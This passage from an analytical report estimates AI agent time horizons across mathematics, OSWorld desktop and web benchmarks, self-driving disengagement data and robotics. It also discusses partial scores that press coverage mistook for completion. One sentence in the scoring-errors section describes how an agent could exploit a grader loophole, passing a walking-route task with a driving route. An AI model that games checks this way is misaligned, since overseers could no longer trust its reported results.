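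Tests on ordinary professional work have been less favourable. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Ramez Naam, an author and investor whose analysis Faisal summarises, used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 and 16 minutes on real tasks, dozens of times shorter than METR's trend implies.

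### Mathematics has outgrown its benchmarks

Skill in mathematics and skill in software do not always go together, even among the best models. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with separate versions for different subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A horizon measured in one subject may therefore not reliably predict the horizon in the other.

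In 2025 METR could still estimate horizons of an hour or more from mathematics contests. Models have since improved so much that even the hardest standard benchmark, Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, no longer works for this purpose. Tier 4 contains unpublished, research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, Latent.Space reports. It also solved the one remaining problem that no earlier AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

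A score this high gives almost no information about the length of the horizon. A success rate of 97.6% means odds of about 41 to one. Under METR's method for benchmarks with a single published score, the horizon is 72 times the typical length of a problem if the slope is 0.6, 8.5 times if it is 1.2, and more than 5,000 times if it is 0.3. If a typical problem took a specialist 20 hours, the horizon could be anything from four working weeks to 50 working years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%, which alone raises the middle estimate from 72 times to 90.

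The human times are also uncertain. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in 2024, before it added Tier 4, it estimated that a typical problem took a specialist several hours and the hardest took days. Mathematicians made these estimates without timing people on the whole set.

### Proofs that nobody can time

In autumn 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

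People played different roles in these results. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was therefore a collaboration in which the AI did a growing share of the work, and cannot count as a long task the AI completed alone.

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones, involved less guidance. The startup Physical Superintelligence ran its research system on an unreleased Anthropic model, and the system found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). People built the system and picked the problem. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique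 Games Conjecture, which it credits to its AI. That conjecture concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems.

None of these proofs has a usable human completion time, because no person had completed the task. METR's correction for human failures does not help, since it would divide by a success rate of zero. Adding up the years mathematicians spent on the Riemann hypothesis would not work either, because much of that effort went into related theorems or failed approaches, and it was spread over many people who built on each other's results.

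An expert's estimate of the time needed would not help either, because the expert would have to imagine how the work would go, and before November nobody knew what a successful proof of the Riemann hypothesis would involve. Timing a mathematician on it now would not help, because the proof is public and even a mathematician who had not read it would know that one exists.

The length of a proof does not measure how long a person would need to produce it. On 25 November, five days after the first release, a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared that was more than 200 times shorter than the original. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that his computer checks confirmed both versions. The three days that Physical Superintelligence's system ran measure the machine's time rather than a person's.

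Measuring a horizon also requires a success rate over many tasks of known length. The solved conjectures are the cases that made the news, and there is no count of the open problems on which the same systems failed. Even a complete count would not show what made each problem hard. A conjecture can stay open for decades because it needs one unfamiliar idea, and finding that idea is different from keeping thousands of dependent steps consistent. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI's proof introduces a completely new construction. That is strong evidence of originality, but only indirect evidence that an agent could manage a week of ordinary work.

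## Desktop and web tasks

The best computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen, now complete a larger share of short desktop tasks than people did when the standard test appeared. On tasks that take a person an hour or two, the best agents with published completion rates finish slightly more than 40%. That implies a time horizon of about an hour in September 2026, up from about two minutes in early 2025. METR's time horizon for software tasks is now 27 hours.

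### Short desktop tasks

The standard test is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks in real programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. A script first sets up a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with the files and settings the task needs. The agent reads the instruction, looks at a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click or a line of typing. It then gets a new screenshot and continues until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. A second script marks the task right or wrong based only on the final state of the machine, such as the contents of a saved file.

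The benchmark's tasks are short, with a median human time of about two minutes. People completed 72.4% of them, while the best model completed 12.2% when the benchmark appeared in April 2024. Models lacked knowledge of how the programs worked and were bad at grounding, which means finding the exact place on the screen that an instruction refers to.

Some of the tasks use live websites, which change over time. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, collected about 300 reports of problems, such as shopping sites that blocked agents as robots. In July 2025 it released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, for which it runs the official tests itself. The table shows how the highest official score for a single model has risen. All figures except the first come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results.

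| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (original tasks) | Best model at launch | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Fable 5's 86.0% was still the latest official record for a single model when Yutori updated its copy on 7 August. In July, an agent that can write code as well as click, from the company Intelligence Indeed, scored 90.2%.

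Agents first passed the human score in December 2025, when Simular's Agent S3 reached 72.6%. It made ten attempts at each task and picked one. A version that made only one attempt scored 66.0%. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human score comes from the original tasks, before the repairs.

Scores also depend on how many steps an agent may take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. A difference of a few points between two agents may therefore reflect different step limits rather than different skill.

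### Websites

WebArena, the web benchmark in METR's 2025 comparison, has 812 tasks on copies of everyday websites. Programs check the agent's answer, the address of the page it ends on and that page's content. WebArena no longer seems to be a standard test. It is not among the six current benchmarks that Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* tracks, and Anthropic does not include it in the results for its newest model. WebArena is therefore of little use for judging web agents in late 2026.

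Online-Mind2Web tests agents on the live web instead, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. In August 2026 the best agent, Hark, completed 97.7% of them according to human judges. But the tasks are short, and the benchmark counts one as hard if it needs 11 or more steps, whereas a typical OSWorld task takes an agent about 30. Since the benchmark groups tasks by steps and not by human time, its scores do not give a time horizon.

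Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell sharply on longer tasks across three desktop tests. It completed 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified and, according to its developer, 62.0% of MyPCBench, a set of 184 personal-assistant tasks on a computer with one user's accounts and history. The MyPCBench tasks took an earlier Claude model about 46 steps on average. On OSWorld 2.0, where another Claude model averaged 318 steps, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%. The three tests differ in more than length, so length may not explain the whole drop.

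### Workflows of an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. That is 48 times the median for the original *OSWorld*, and about 70% of the tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. The lab and its collaborators hosted 31 websites for the benchmark, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so that the sites would not change between tests.

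In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's rules, finds the receipts in an email account and compares them with bank transactions. The claim also needs personal details that appear only in an earlier report. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another language model with a limited set of facts.

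The makers designed each task as a single connected piece of work, as METR requires of long tasks. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks need at least two programs or websites.

Two annotators worked through each task and recorded how long a skilled user should need. These times are less reliable than METR's because the small team that wrote about 90% of the tasks often learned the software from tutorials and manuals. A specialist might be faster than these annotators, and someone new to the task might be slower.

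Programs check the final state of each task against an average of about 27 checkpoints. Language models judge results that a program cannot easily check, such as whether an email suits its purpose, and their judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. The benchmark reports both binary completion, which is the share of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint, and a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints it met.

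Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in June 2026, finishing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 finished 13.0% with a partial score of 49.5%, and none of the three Chinese models in the comparison finished more than 5%. Finished tasks account for 20.6 points of Opus 4.8's partial score, so it must have met about 43% of the checkpoints in the tasks it did not finish.

Finishing a task is much harder than meeting most of its checkpoints. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent passed or failed each one independently, it would have to meet 97.5% of them to finish half of its tasks and 94% to finish 20.6%. Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of its tasks but met only 54.8% of checkpoints on average, so its results must have varied a lot from task to task.

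A higher step limit would probably not have helped much. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 finished 4.6% with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. Computing for Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task attempted, or about $350 per task finished.

Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any longer task. *OSWorld 2.0* describes length as a hard limit for current agents, but an agent that can sometimes finish such long tasks could also score zero by chance. For example, an agent with a horizon of ten minutes and a slope of 0.6 should finish about 7% of tasks that take 200 minutes, so it would fail all of a dozen such tasks about 40% of the time.

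Short tasks were not reliably easy for agents. In the benchmark, a task counts as easy for people if it takes less than 30 minutes, and as hard for agents if the average partial score of five models is below 30%. Only 11% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44% were hard for them. For instance, people can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. The percentages are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the easy group contains very few tasks, so their exact values mean little.

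### Partial scores mistaken for success rates

The much higher scores that developers reported over the summer include partial credit, according to Steel.dev, which tracks such results and notes how each developer obtained them. By August 2026, OpenAI had reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 and Simular 73.0% for its agent Sai. Sai fully completed 28.25% of the tasks.

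Some press coverage mistook partial credit for task completion. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) called Sai's result a success rate and inferred that the agent could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human intervention. The agent finished slightly more than a quarter. An expense claim that meets 20 of its 27 checkpoints may still have the wrong amount or lack a receipt, and someone has to find the mistake.

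Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better when few of them complete any tasks, while Epoch AI plots binary completion. Only the binary score can be converted into a time horizon.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the model a partial score of 77.9% and a binary score of 41.7%, averaged over five runs. Fable 5.1 automatically scored zero on any task where its safeguards against misuse intervened, so the figures probably understate its ability slightly.

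Reported scores for a single model can differ widely. On its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, the data company Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, with binary scores of 31.4% and 44.3%, and does not explain the difference. Anthropic reports 39.6%. Snorkel AI lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%, while Steel.dev gives Meta's own result as 32.0%. The benchmark's makers revised the tasks in August, so different task versions may explain some of these differences.

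With only 108 tasks, a binary score near 40% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. In one set of results on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5 finished 36.9% of the tasks at high effort but 33.3% at the next higher setting, even though its partial score rose from 68.9% to 73.1%.

Models released since then have only partial scores. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which Steel.dev identifies as a partial score on the offline subset of the tasks. The model took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, so it was about two and a half times as fast as a person on a task of median length. Agents usually have a larger speed advantage in software.

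The newest results are for OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists partial scores, again on offline tasks, of 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on the same tasks, so Fable 5.2 missed about a third fewer checkpoints.

These figures are not enough to work out how many tasks the newer models finish. If Fable 5.2 met 62% of the checkpoints in its unfinished tasks, as Fable 5.1 did in August, a partial score of 89.3% would mean it finished about 72% of the tasks. If it met 80% of those checkpoints, it would have finished about 47%.

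### Errors in the scoring

Computer-use benchmarks sometimes mark correct work as wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The study concluded that 15.3% of the failure marks were wrong (95% confidence interval 10 to 22%). In about two-thirds of these cases the agent had succeeded but the checking program rejected its work, and in the rest the task was impossible.

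The error rate was 17.5% for OSWorld and 21.7% for WebArena, although the WebArena figure comes from only 23 attempts. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. In a WebArena task, the agent was marked as failing even though it correctly listed five book recommendations. The checks in WorkArena, which covers business software, produced no definite errors in 24 attempts, so such errors can be avoided.

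The audit covered only failures, so it cannot show how often benchmarks pass incorrect work. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route but the program checks only the places along the way, so an agent could pass with a driving route. The benchmark's makers looked for such loopholes by hand and with coding agents, but they warn that agents may still find others.

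Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the original OSWorld's tasks are invalid because of serious errors. It also found that many instructions are moderately ambiguous and that agents can do much of the benchmark with scripts instead of the mouse. Errors matter more as agents improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. If a tenth of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified are still impossible to pass, they account for 10 of the 14 percentage points between Claude Fable 5's score and 100%.

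Anthropic reported faults in how some OSWorld 2.0 tasks were set up and graded, then retested two unchanged models on the corrected August version. Claude Opus 5's partial score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 66.1% to 72.9%.

Binary completion is especially sensitive to grading errors because one faulty checkpoint fails the whole task. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 1% chance of rejecting correct work, a perfect agent would still fail 24% of tasks. Real faults probably cluster in a few tasks, which would reduce the loss.

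### A horizon of about an hour

METR's method for benchmarks with a single published score gives a rough horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 from each version of OSWorld. With a slope of 0.6, and treating every task as having the median length,

horizon = median human time × 2^(ln(odds of success) / 0.6)

OSWorld 2.0 (20.6% at 96 minutes): 96 × 2^(−2.25) ≈ 20 minutes

OSWorld-Verified (83.5% at 2 minutes): 2 × 2^(2.70) ≈ 13 minutes

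The two estimates agree well, considering that one test has tasks 48 times as long as the other. Fitting a single curve through both scores, without assuming a slope, gives a slope of 0.53 and a horizon of about 17 minutes. This somewhat supports METR's assumed slope of 0.6 for computer use, although the longer tasks are also harder in other ways, which may make the slope look steeper than it is.

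The next table applies the same method to other binary scores on OSWorld 2.0. The first two rows are the makers' results from June. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Snorkel AI, and the score for Sai comes from Simular. The last three rows are Anthropic's results on the corrected August tasks.

| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Rough horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 11 minutes |
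| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 31 minutes |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | 33 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | 59 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 65 minutes |

Using partial scores by mistake would change the picture completely. Sai's 73.0% would give it a horizon of five hours instead of 33 minutes.

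The estimate for Fable 5.1 depends little on the slope, because the model's score is close to 50%. A slope of 0.3 would give 44 minutes and a slope of 1.2 would give 79. The small number of tasks adds more uncertainty, since the nine-point margin of error alone allows a range of about 40 to 100 minutes. The rise from 20 minutes in June to 65 in September overstates the progress, because the corrections to the tasks raised the later scores.

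For weaker models, the method probably gives horizons that are too long. The overall scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 imply horizons of about 11 to 17 minutes. But they finished only 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and if those tasks typically take half an hour, the same slope gives a horizon of six to eight minutes. The short tasks were evidently harder than expected for their length.

OSWorld-Verified no longer gives a useful estimate of the best models' time horizons. Fable 5's score of 86.0% implies a horizon of 16 minutes, but if a tenth of the tasks are impossible, the model passed nearly 96% of the rest, which implies a horizon of more than an hour.

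METR's figure of 27 hours for software is about 25 times the 65 minutes reached on desktop and web tasks in September 2026. The software figure dates from two months after Fable 5.1 came out, however, and at the current pace of progress the gap in September may have been closer to 17-fold. METR estimated a gap of about 50-fold for the best models of March 2025. Growth on desktop and web tasks from two minutes then to 65 minutes in September 2026 is five doublings in 18 months, or one every 3.6 months, the same rate METR now reports for software. That match is partly luck, because the two-minute and 65-minute figures come from different tests.

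Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on software tasks in February 2025, roughly 18 months before Fable 5.1 reached the same horizon in computer use. In 2025, METR estimated that computer use lagged software by about two years. If the computer-use horizon were wrong by a factor of two, the lag would change by about four months, so computer use has probably caught up somewhat, but not by much.

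## Driving and robots

Researchers measure how long a system drives before something goes wrong, because driving, unlike a desktop task, has no end point at which a program can check whether the agent finished. By one measure, Tesla's driver-assistance software had a 50% horizon of about 34 hours in June 2026, longer than METR's 27 hours for software tasks. This does not mean driving is the more advanced field, because the hours of a drive depend on one another far less than the hours of a project do. For robots that handle objects, there is too little data on how long people take to do the same tasks to calculate a reliable horizon.

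The driving systems are also not AI agents in the sense of language models that use tools. Tesla, for example, trains a specialised neural network to imitate good human drivers, so its results don't show how well a general-purpose model would drive.

### From failure intervals to a horizon

If a system is equally likely to fail at any moment, its chance of success follows the half-life curve described earlier, and its 50% horizon is 0.69 times the average time between failures. A system that fails once every 10 hours on average therefore has a 50% horizon of about 7 hours, an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours and a 99% horizon of six minutes. Its chance of running for 40 hours without failing is less than 2%.

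METR applied this reasoning to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person watches. It counted each disengagement, when the driver took over, as a failure. The data came from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys of owners with records from two third-party apps. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and assumed speeds of 30 mph in the city and 60 mph on the highway. The average speed is then 40 mph, because the car spends twice as long on the city half. At that speed, 400 miles between disengagements is 10 hours of driving, which gives a horizon of 7 hours.

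The driver decides when to disengage the system, so the horizon is shorter for nervous drivers than for relaxed ones. METR also warned that people may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. The constant failure rate is an approximation, and if failures cluster on difficult roads, the horizon will be much longer on an easy commute than in a busy city centre.

### Tesla and Waymo in 2026

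The tracker's newer data show a large improvement. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth put version 14 of Tesla's software at about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement in June 2026, compared with 395 for version 13.2.9. At METR's speeds, those distances give horizons of 34 hours and 7 hours. Both would be shorter if Roth had counted every disengagement, as METR did.

The tracker's contributors are volunteers, mostly experienced enthusiasts, and small samples have been misleading before. Version 14.1 seemed to average 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but that figure came from a handful of early drives and fell as more people contributed data.

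Roth estimates that the interval now doubles about once a year. That is faster than the 20-month doubling time METR found in 2025, but much slower than the 3.6 months METR reports for software. On this trend, Tesla would be as reliable by about 2031 as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was when it removed its safety drivers. Roth's range of 2030 to 2033 looks too narrow, because the fit uses six data points and its 90% interval spans a factor of about 100 by 2032, equivalent to more than six years of progress at that rate.

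Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a vendor's blog post, repeats Tesla's August claim of more than 25,000 miles between interventions, 13 times the tracker's figure. Tesla may be counting fewer kinds of takeover, or its fleet may drive easier routes than the volunteers do, so the claim is a weak basis for estimating a horizon.

Crashes are easier to define than takeovers, but they are a poor measure of a system that a person supervises. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, according to Roth. Combined with the tracker's data, that figure implies about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major collision. Either most of those situations would have ended harmlessly without a takeover, or drivers are preventing many crashes, and the data cannot show which.

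Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for European regulators, reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla concedes that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and the driver remains fully responsible throughout. More recent data may be less favourable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, finds that crashes rose faster than mileage as the share of city driving grew from 36% to 42%.

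Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin has a much shorter record. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla says human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Part of that gap may exist because robotaxi companies must report even slight contact that causes damage.

Waymo has the strongest evidence of driving with no human driver in the car. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. These figures are Waymo's own, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for people.

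The California DMV (2026) also collects disengagement data from test vehicles, and recorded more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. Nuro, which tests there, had a disengagement every 646 miles in 2025, down from every 2,044 miles the year before, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Software rarely gets three times worse in a year, so harder routes or more cautious safety drivers may explain much of the drop.

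The next table converts these intervals into horizons, assuming 40 mph for supervised Teslas and 30 mph for the rest.

| Driver | What counts as a failure | Miles per failure | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla version 13.2.9, supervised | Critical disengagement | 395 | 7 hours |
| Nuro test vehicles, 2025 | Disengagement | 646 | 15 hours |
| Tesla version 14, supervised | Critical disengagement | 1,950 | 34 hours |
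| Tesla robotaxis, Austin | Any reported crash | 57,000 | 55 days |
| People, on Waymo's roads | Injury crash | 265,000 | 8 months |
| Waymo | Injury crash | 1.5 million | 4 years |
| Tesla, supervised | Major collision | 5.3 million | 10 years |

The definition of failure affects the horizon more than the choice of company does. Tesla's supervised software has a horizon of 34 hours under one definition and ten years of nonstop driving under another. The ten-year figure does not mean it is safer than Waymo, because a person is ready to take over and the figure counts major collisions, which are rarer than the injury crashes counted for Waymo.

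The closest equivalent to METR's figure would be how often a driverless car needs help from a remote worker, but no company publishes this. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, and all of them refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026). The type of help also differs between companies. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, while Waymo's only advise the software.

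Waymo's staffing figures are too limited to show how far its cars drive between requests for help. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. The cars therefore drove about 340 miles for each hour a worker was on duty. If each request takes a minute, a car needs help about every six miles if the workers handle requests constantly, or every 570 miles if they spend 1% of their time on requests.

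Crash records leave out serious driving errors that don't cause a crash. In a case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information.

### Why a long drive is not a long project

A car that needs rescue once every 49 hours and a software agent that completes half of its 34-hour projects both have a 34-hour horizon. However, to drive safely in hour 30, the car needs to know its route and surroundings, but hardly anything about hour three. By METR's definition, a long drive is therefore closer to a series of short tasks than to one long task. Similarly, a thermostat running for ten years without a fault is not evidence that it could manage a ten-year project.

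Failures also have different consequences in driving and software. When a Tesla driver takes over for a few seconds, the rest of the journey is usually unaffected, whereas one wrong assumption early in a software project can spoil everything built on it. However, a software agent can make dozens of mistakes, find them in testing and still hand in correct work, but a car cannot undo a collision. The driving horizon therefore measures how rarely errors happen, and the software horizon measures how often the final result is right.

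### Robots in homes and factories

Robotics companies report high success rates on narrow jobs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a 99.1% success rate from Sunday Robotics for folding laundry in homes its system had not seen. Dyna Robotics says its Dyna-2 system met customers' acceptance criteria 87% of the time at new sites. For longer jobs, Figure AI has shown a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, and Dyna Robotics has shown an hour-long laundry-room workflow.

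The analysis gives no trial counts for these results and describes the hour-long workflow as a demonstration by a single company. A demonstration shows that a robot can finish a job, but not how often it succeeds.

None of these results gives a horizon, because none includes the time a person would take. If the 99.1% success rate applies to each garment independently, the robot would have an even chance of folding about 77 garments in a row without a failure. Converting that to hours would require timing a person folding the same garments, and the result would still describe 77 short tasks rather than one long one.

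Researchers have also tested GPT-6 Astra as the controller of simulated robots, with more detail about the attempts:

| Test | Length | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RoboQuest, kitchen tasks | 10.4 minutes of simulated time on average | 23.2% |
| RoboDojo, 42 tasks within an arm's reach | 8 to 76 seconds of motion | 22 to 85%, depending on the set-up |

Results on RoboDojo depend heavily on the evaluation rules. One evaluation reported 81.9% when it gave the model five attempts at each task and up to ten times the usual number of steps. In another study, 97 of a system's 99 successes came after the benchmark's normal step limit, and enforcing the limit would have cut its success rate from 47.1% to 1.0%.

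In the longest household test in the analysis, which is also simulated, a mobile robot with persistent memory worked through 25 kitchen tasks in a row without anyone resetting the scene. The run took more than three hours, or about seven minutes per task. Remembering where things are helps the robot, but the run counts as one three-hour task only if each task builds on the last.

Human times are available for one test on a real robot arm, in which AI coding agents took about 30 minutes on tasks that a person completes in 20 seconds. The agents were therefore about 90 times slower than a person, whereas in software they are usually several times faster. This comparison doesn't give a horizon, because that also requires a success rate.

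METR's 2025 comparison included a robot benchmark, RLBench, with 18 simulated tasks. METR used the length of the recorded demonstrations as the human time, and said it still needed results for individual RLBench tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends measuring robot work in skilled human time, as METR does for software, and reporting the robot's own time separately. Until evaluators do this, the lengths of robot tasks are a poor measure of how far robots lag behind software agents.

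### The conditions that helped software agents

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* explains the lag by four conditions that software meets and robotics largely does not.

| Condition | Software | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| An interface that suits the model | The agent reads text and acts by writing text or code | Sensors give a partial, noisy view, and commands take effect through motors, with a delay |
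| Checkable outcomes | Tests give fast, repeatable results | Checks are slow, costly and hard to repeat |
| Abundant data | The public has shared code for decades | Robots must produce much of their data by operating |
| Cheap environments | Developers can copy, reset and run thousands at once | Real scenes take time to reset, often by hand, and simulators handle contact poorly |

Even a good camera does not show an object's weight, its friction or how firmly a gripper is holding it. Robots can carry touch sensors, but touch data are the scarcest kind.

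The shortage of data is severe for robots that handle objects. To build DROID, a widely used dataset, 50 people on three continents spent a year recording 76,000 robot movements, which totaled about 350 hours. In contrast, OpenAI trained its 2021 coding model, Codex, on code from 54 million public repositories that programmers had already written for other purposes.

Driving complicates this explanation. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that Tesla's fleet was covering about 29 million miles a day in late April 2026. At the tracker's rate, that would produce roughly 15,000 critical disengagements a day, so Tesla has plenty of miles and mistakes to learn from. Its progress has still been much slower than progress in software, so plentiful data are evidently not enough, at least when the system must be reliable enough to carry passengers unsupervised.

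Simulation can replace slow trials on real robots for some skills. A four-legged robot learned to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes of training, using thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Simulators reproduce that kind of motion well, but they model cloth, liquids and close-fitting parts less accurately. These are common in kitchens and factories, and skills learned by handling them in simulation often fail to carry over to a real robot.

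Physical control also adds three constraints: the world keeps changing while the model decides, many actions can't be undone, and robots' bodies change with use. The first is the hardest for large models. GPT-6 Astra took 18.6 seconds per decision when it controlled a robot directly, while ordinary control programs update between 5 and 200 times a second. In another experiment, the model planned a 30-second walk in 250 steps, taking about 40 seconds to plan each one. The planning took nearly three hours in total, and the simulator paused while the model computed each step.

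Models do worse on tests where the world keeps running while they decide what to do. RT-Safe, a simulated city navigation test, compared eight models with and without pauses for these decisions. On its hardest routes, removing the pauses increased collisions twelvefold and cut the share of routes completed safely from 19.8% to 0.7%. The effect was smaller on another benchmark, where Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with pauses and 17 without. How much the delay from deciding matters depends on how quickly the surroundings change.

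Relying on retries is dangerous when actions are permanent. A robot that breaks a glass cannot undo the damage the way a coding agent can restore an earlier version of a program. Retrying can also cause harm when a command worked but its confirmation was lost. If the robot's software repeats the command, the arm may pour a second cup of water into a full cup. The robot has to check the result of its first attempt before retrying, which takes more time.

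Hardware also changes during long jobs. Motors heat up and battery voltage drops under load, so after a few hours the same command produces a weaker or later movement. One simulation study altered only the hardware and set-up, such as the camera mounting, the grip pads and the strength of the motors' response. At the most severe setting, the combined success rate of eight robot-control models fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

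The four conditions are a plausible explanation, but the analysis derived them in hindsight from areas where agents had succeeded. Robotics falls short on all four and also faces the extra constraints, so its slow progress is not enough to tell which of them matters most.

### Limits of the model and limits of the body

If a person can do a job by operating a machine remotely, the machine's body is good enough, and any failure to do the job on its own comes from its control. People steered the robots that produced DROID's 76,000 recordings, so those arms can physically do a wide range of short tasks that are still hard for robots to do on their own. People already drive cars well, so a self-driving car's shortcomings must come from its sensors or software.

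Comparisons using the same robot also suggest that performance depends on the model. On RoboDojo, an earlier model completed 0.88% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48% using the same method to control the arm. In HumanCLAW, which tests a simulated humanoid in houses, the best model found its target in 64.9% of attempts but completed the task in only 16.8%. The failures came from losing track of the robot's body rather than failing to recognise the target.

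Better models will not remove every limit. A gripper without touch sensors cannot detect that a cup is starting to slip, whereas a person begins to tighten their grip within about 74 milliseconds. A model also cannot prevent a motor from overheating, although it can slow or rest the arm if it receives the motor's temperature.

Some limits depend on how the model controls the robot's body. Astra's slow decisions matter less when a separate control program handles fast movements, but relying on ready-made skills can reduce a strong model's performance. In one benchmark, restricting GPT-5.6 Sol to such skills raised its success rate from 11% to 63%, but it lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%.

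Short tests probably also understate the share of failures caused by a robot's hardware, because heat and wear build up over hours. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no benchmark that tests a robot on interdependent tasks with shared resources and deadlines, or on a job lasting several days.

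## How much of the gap comes from seeing and operating the screen

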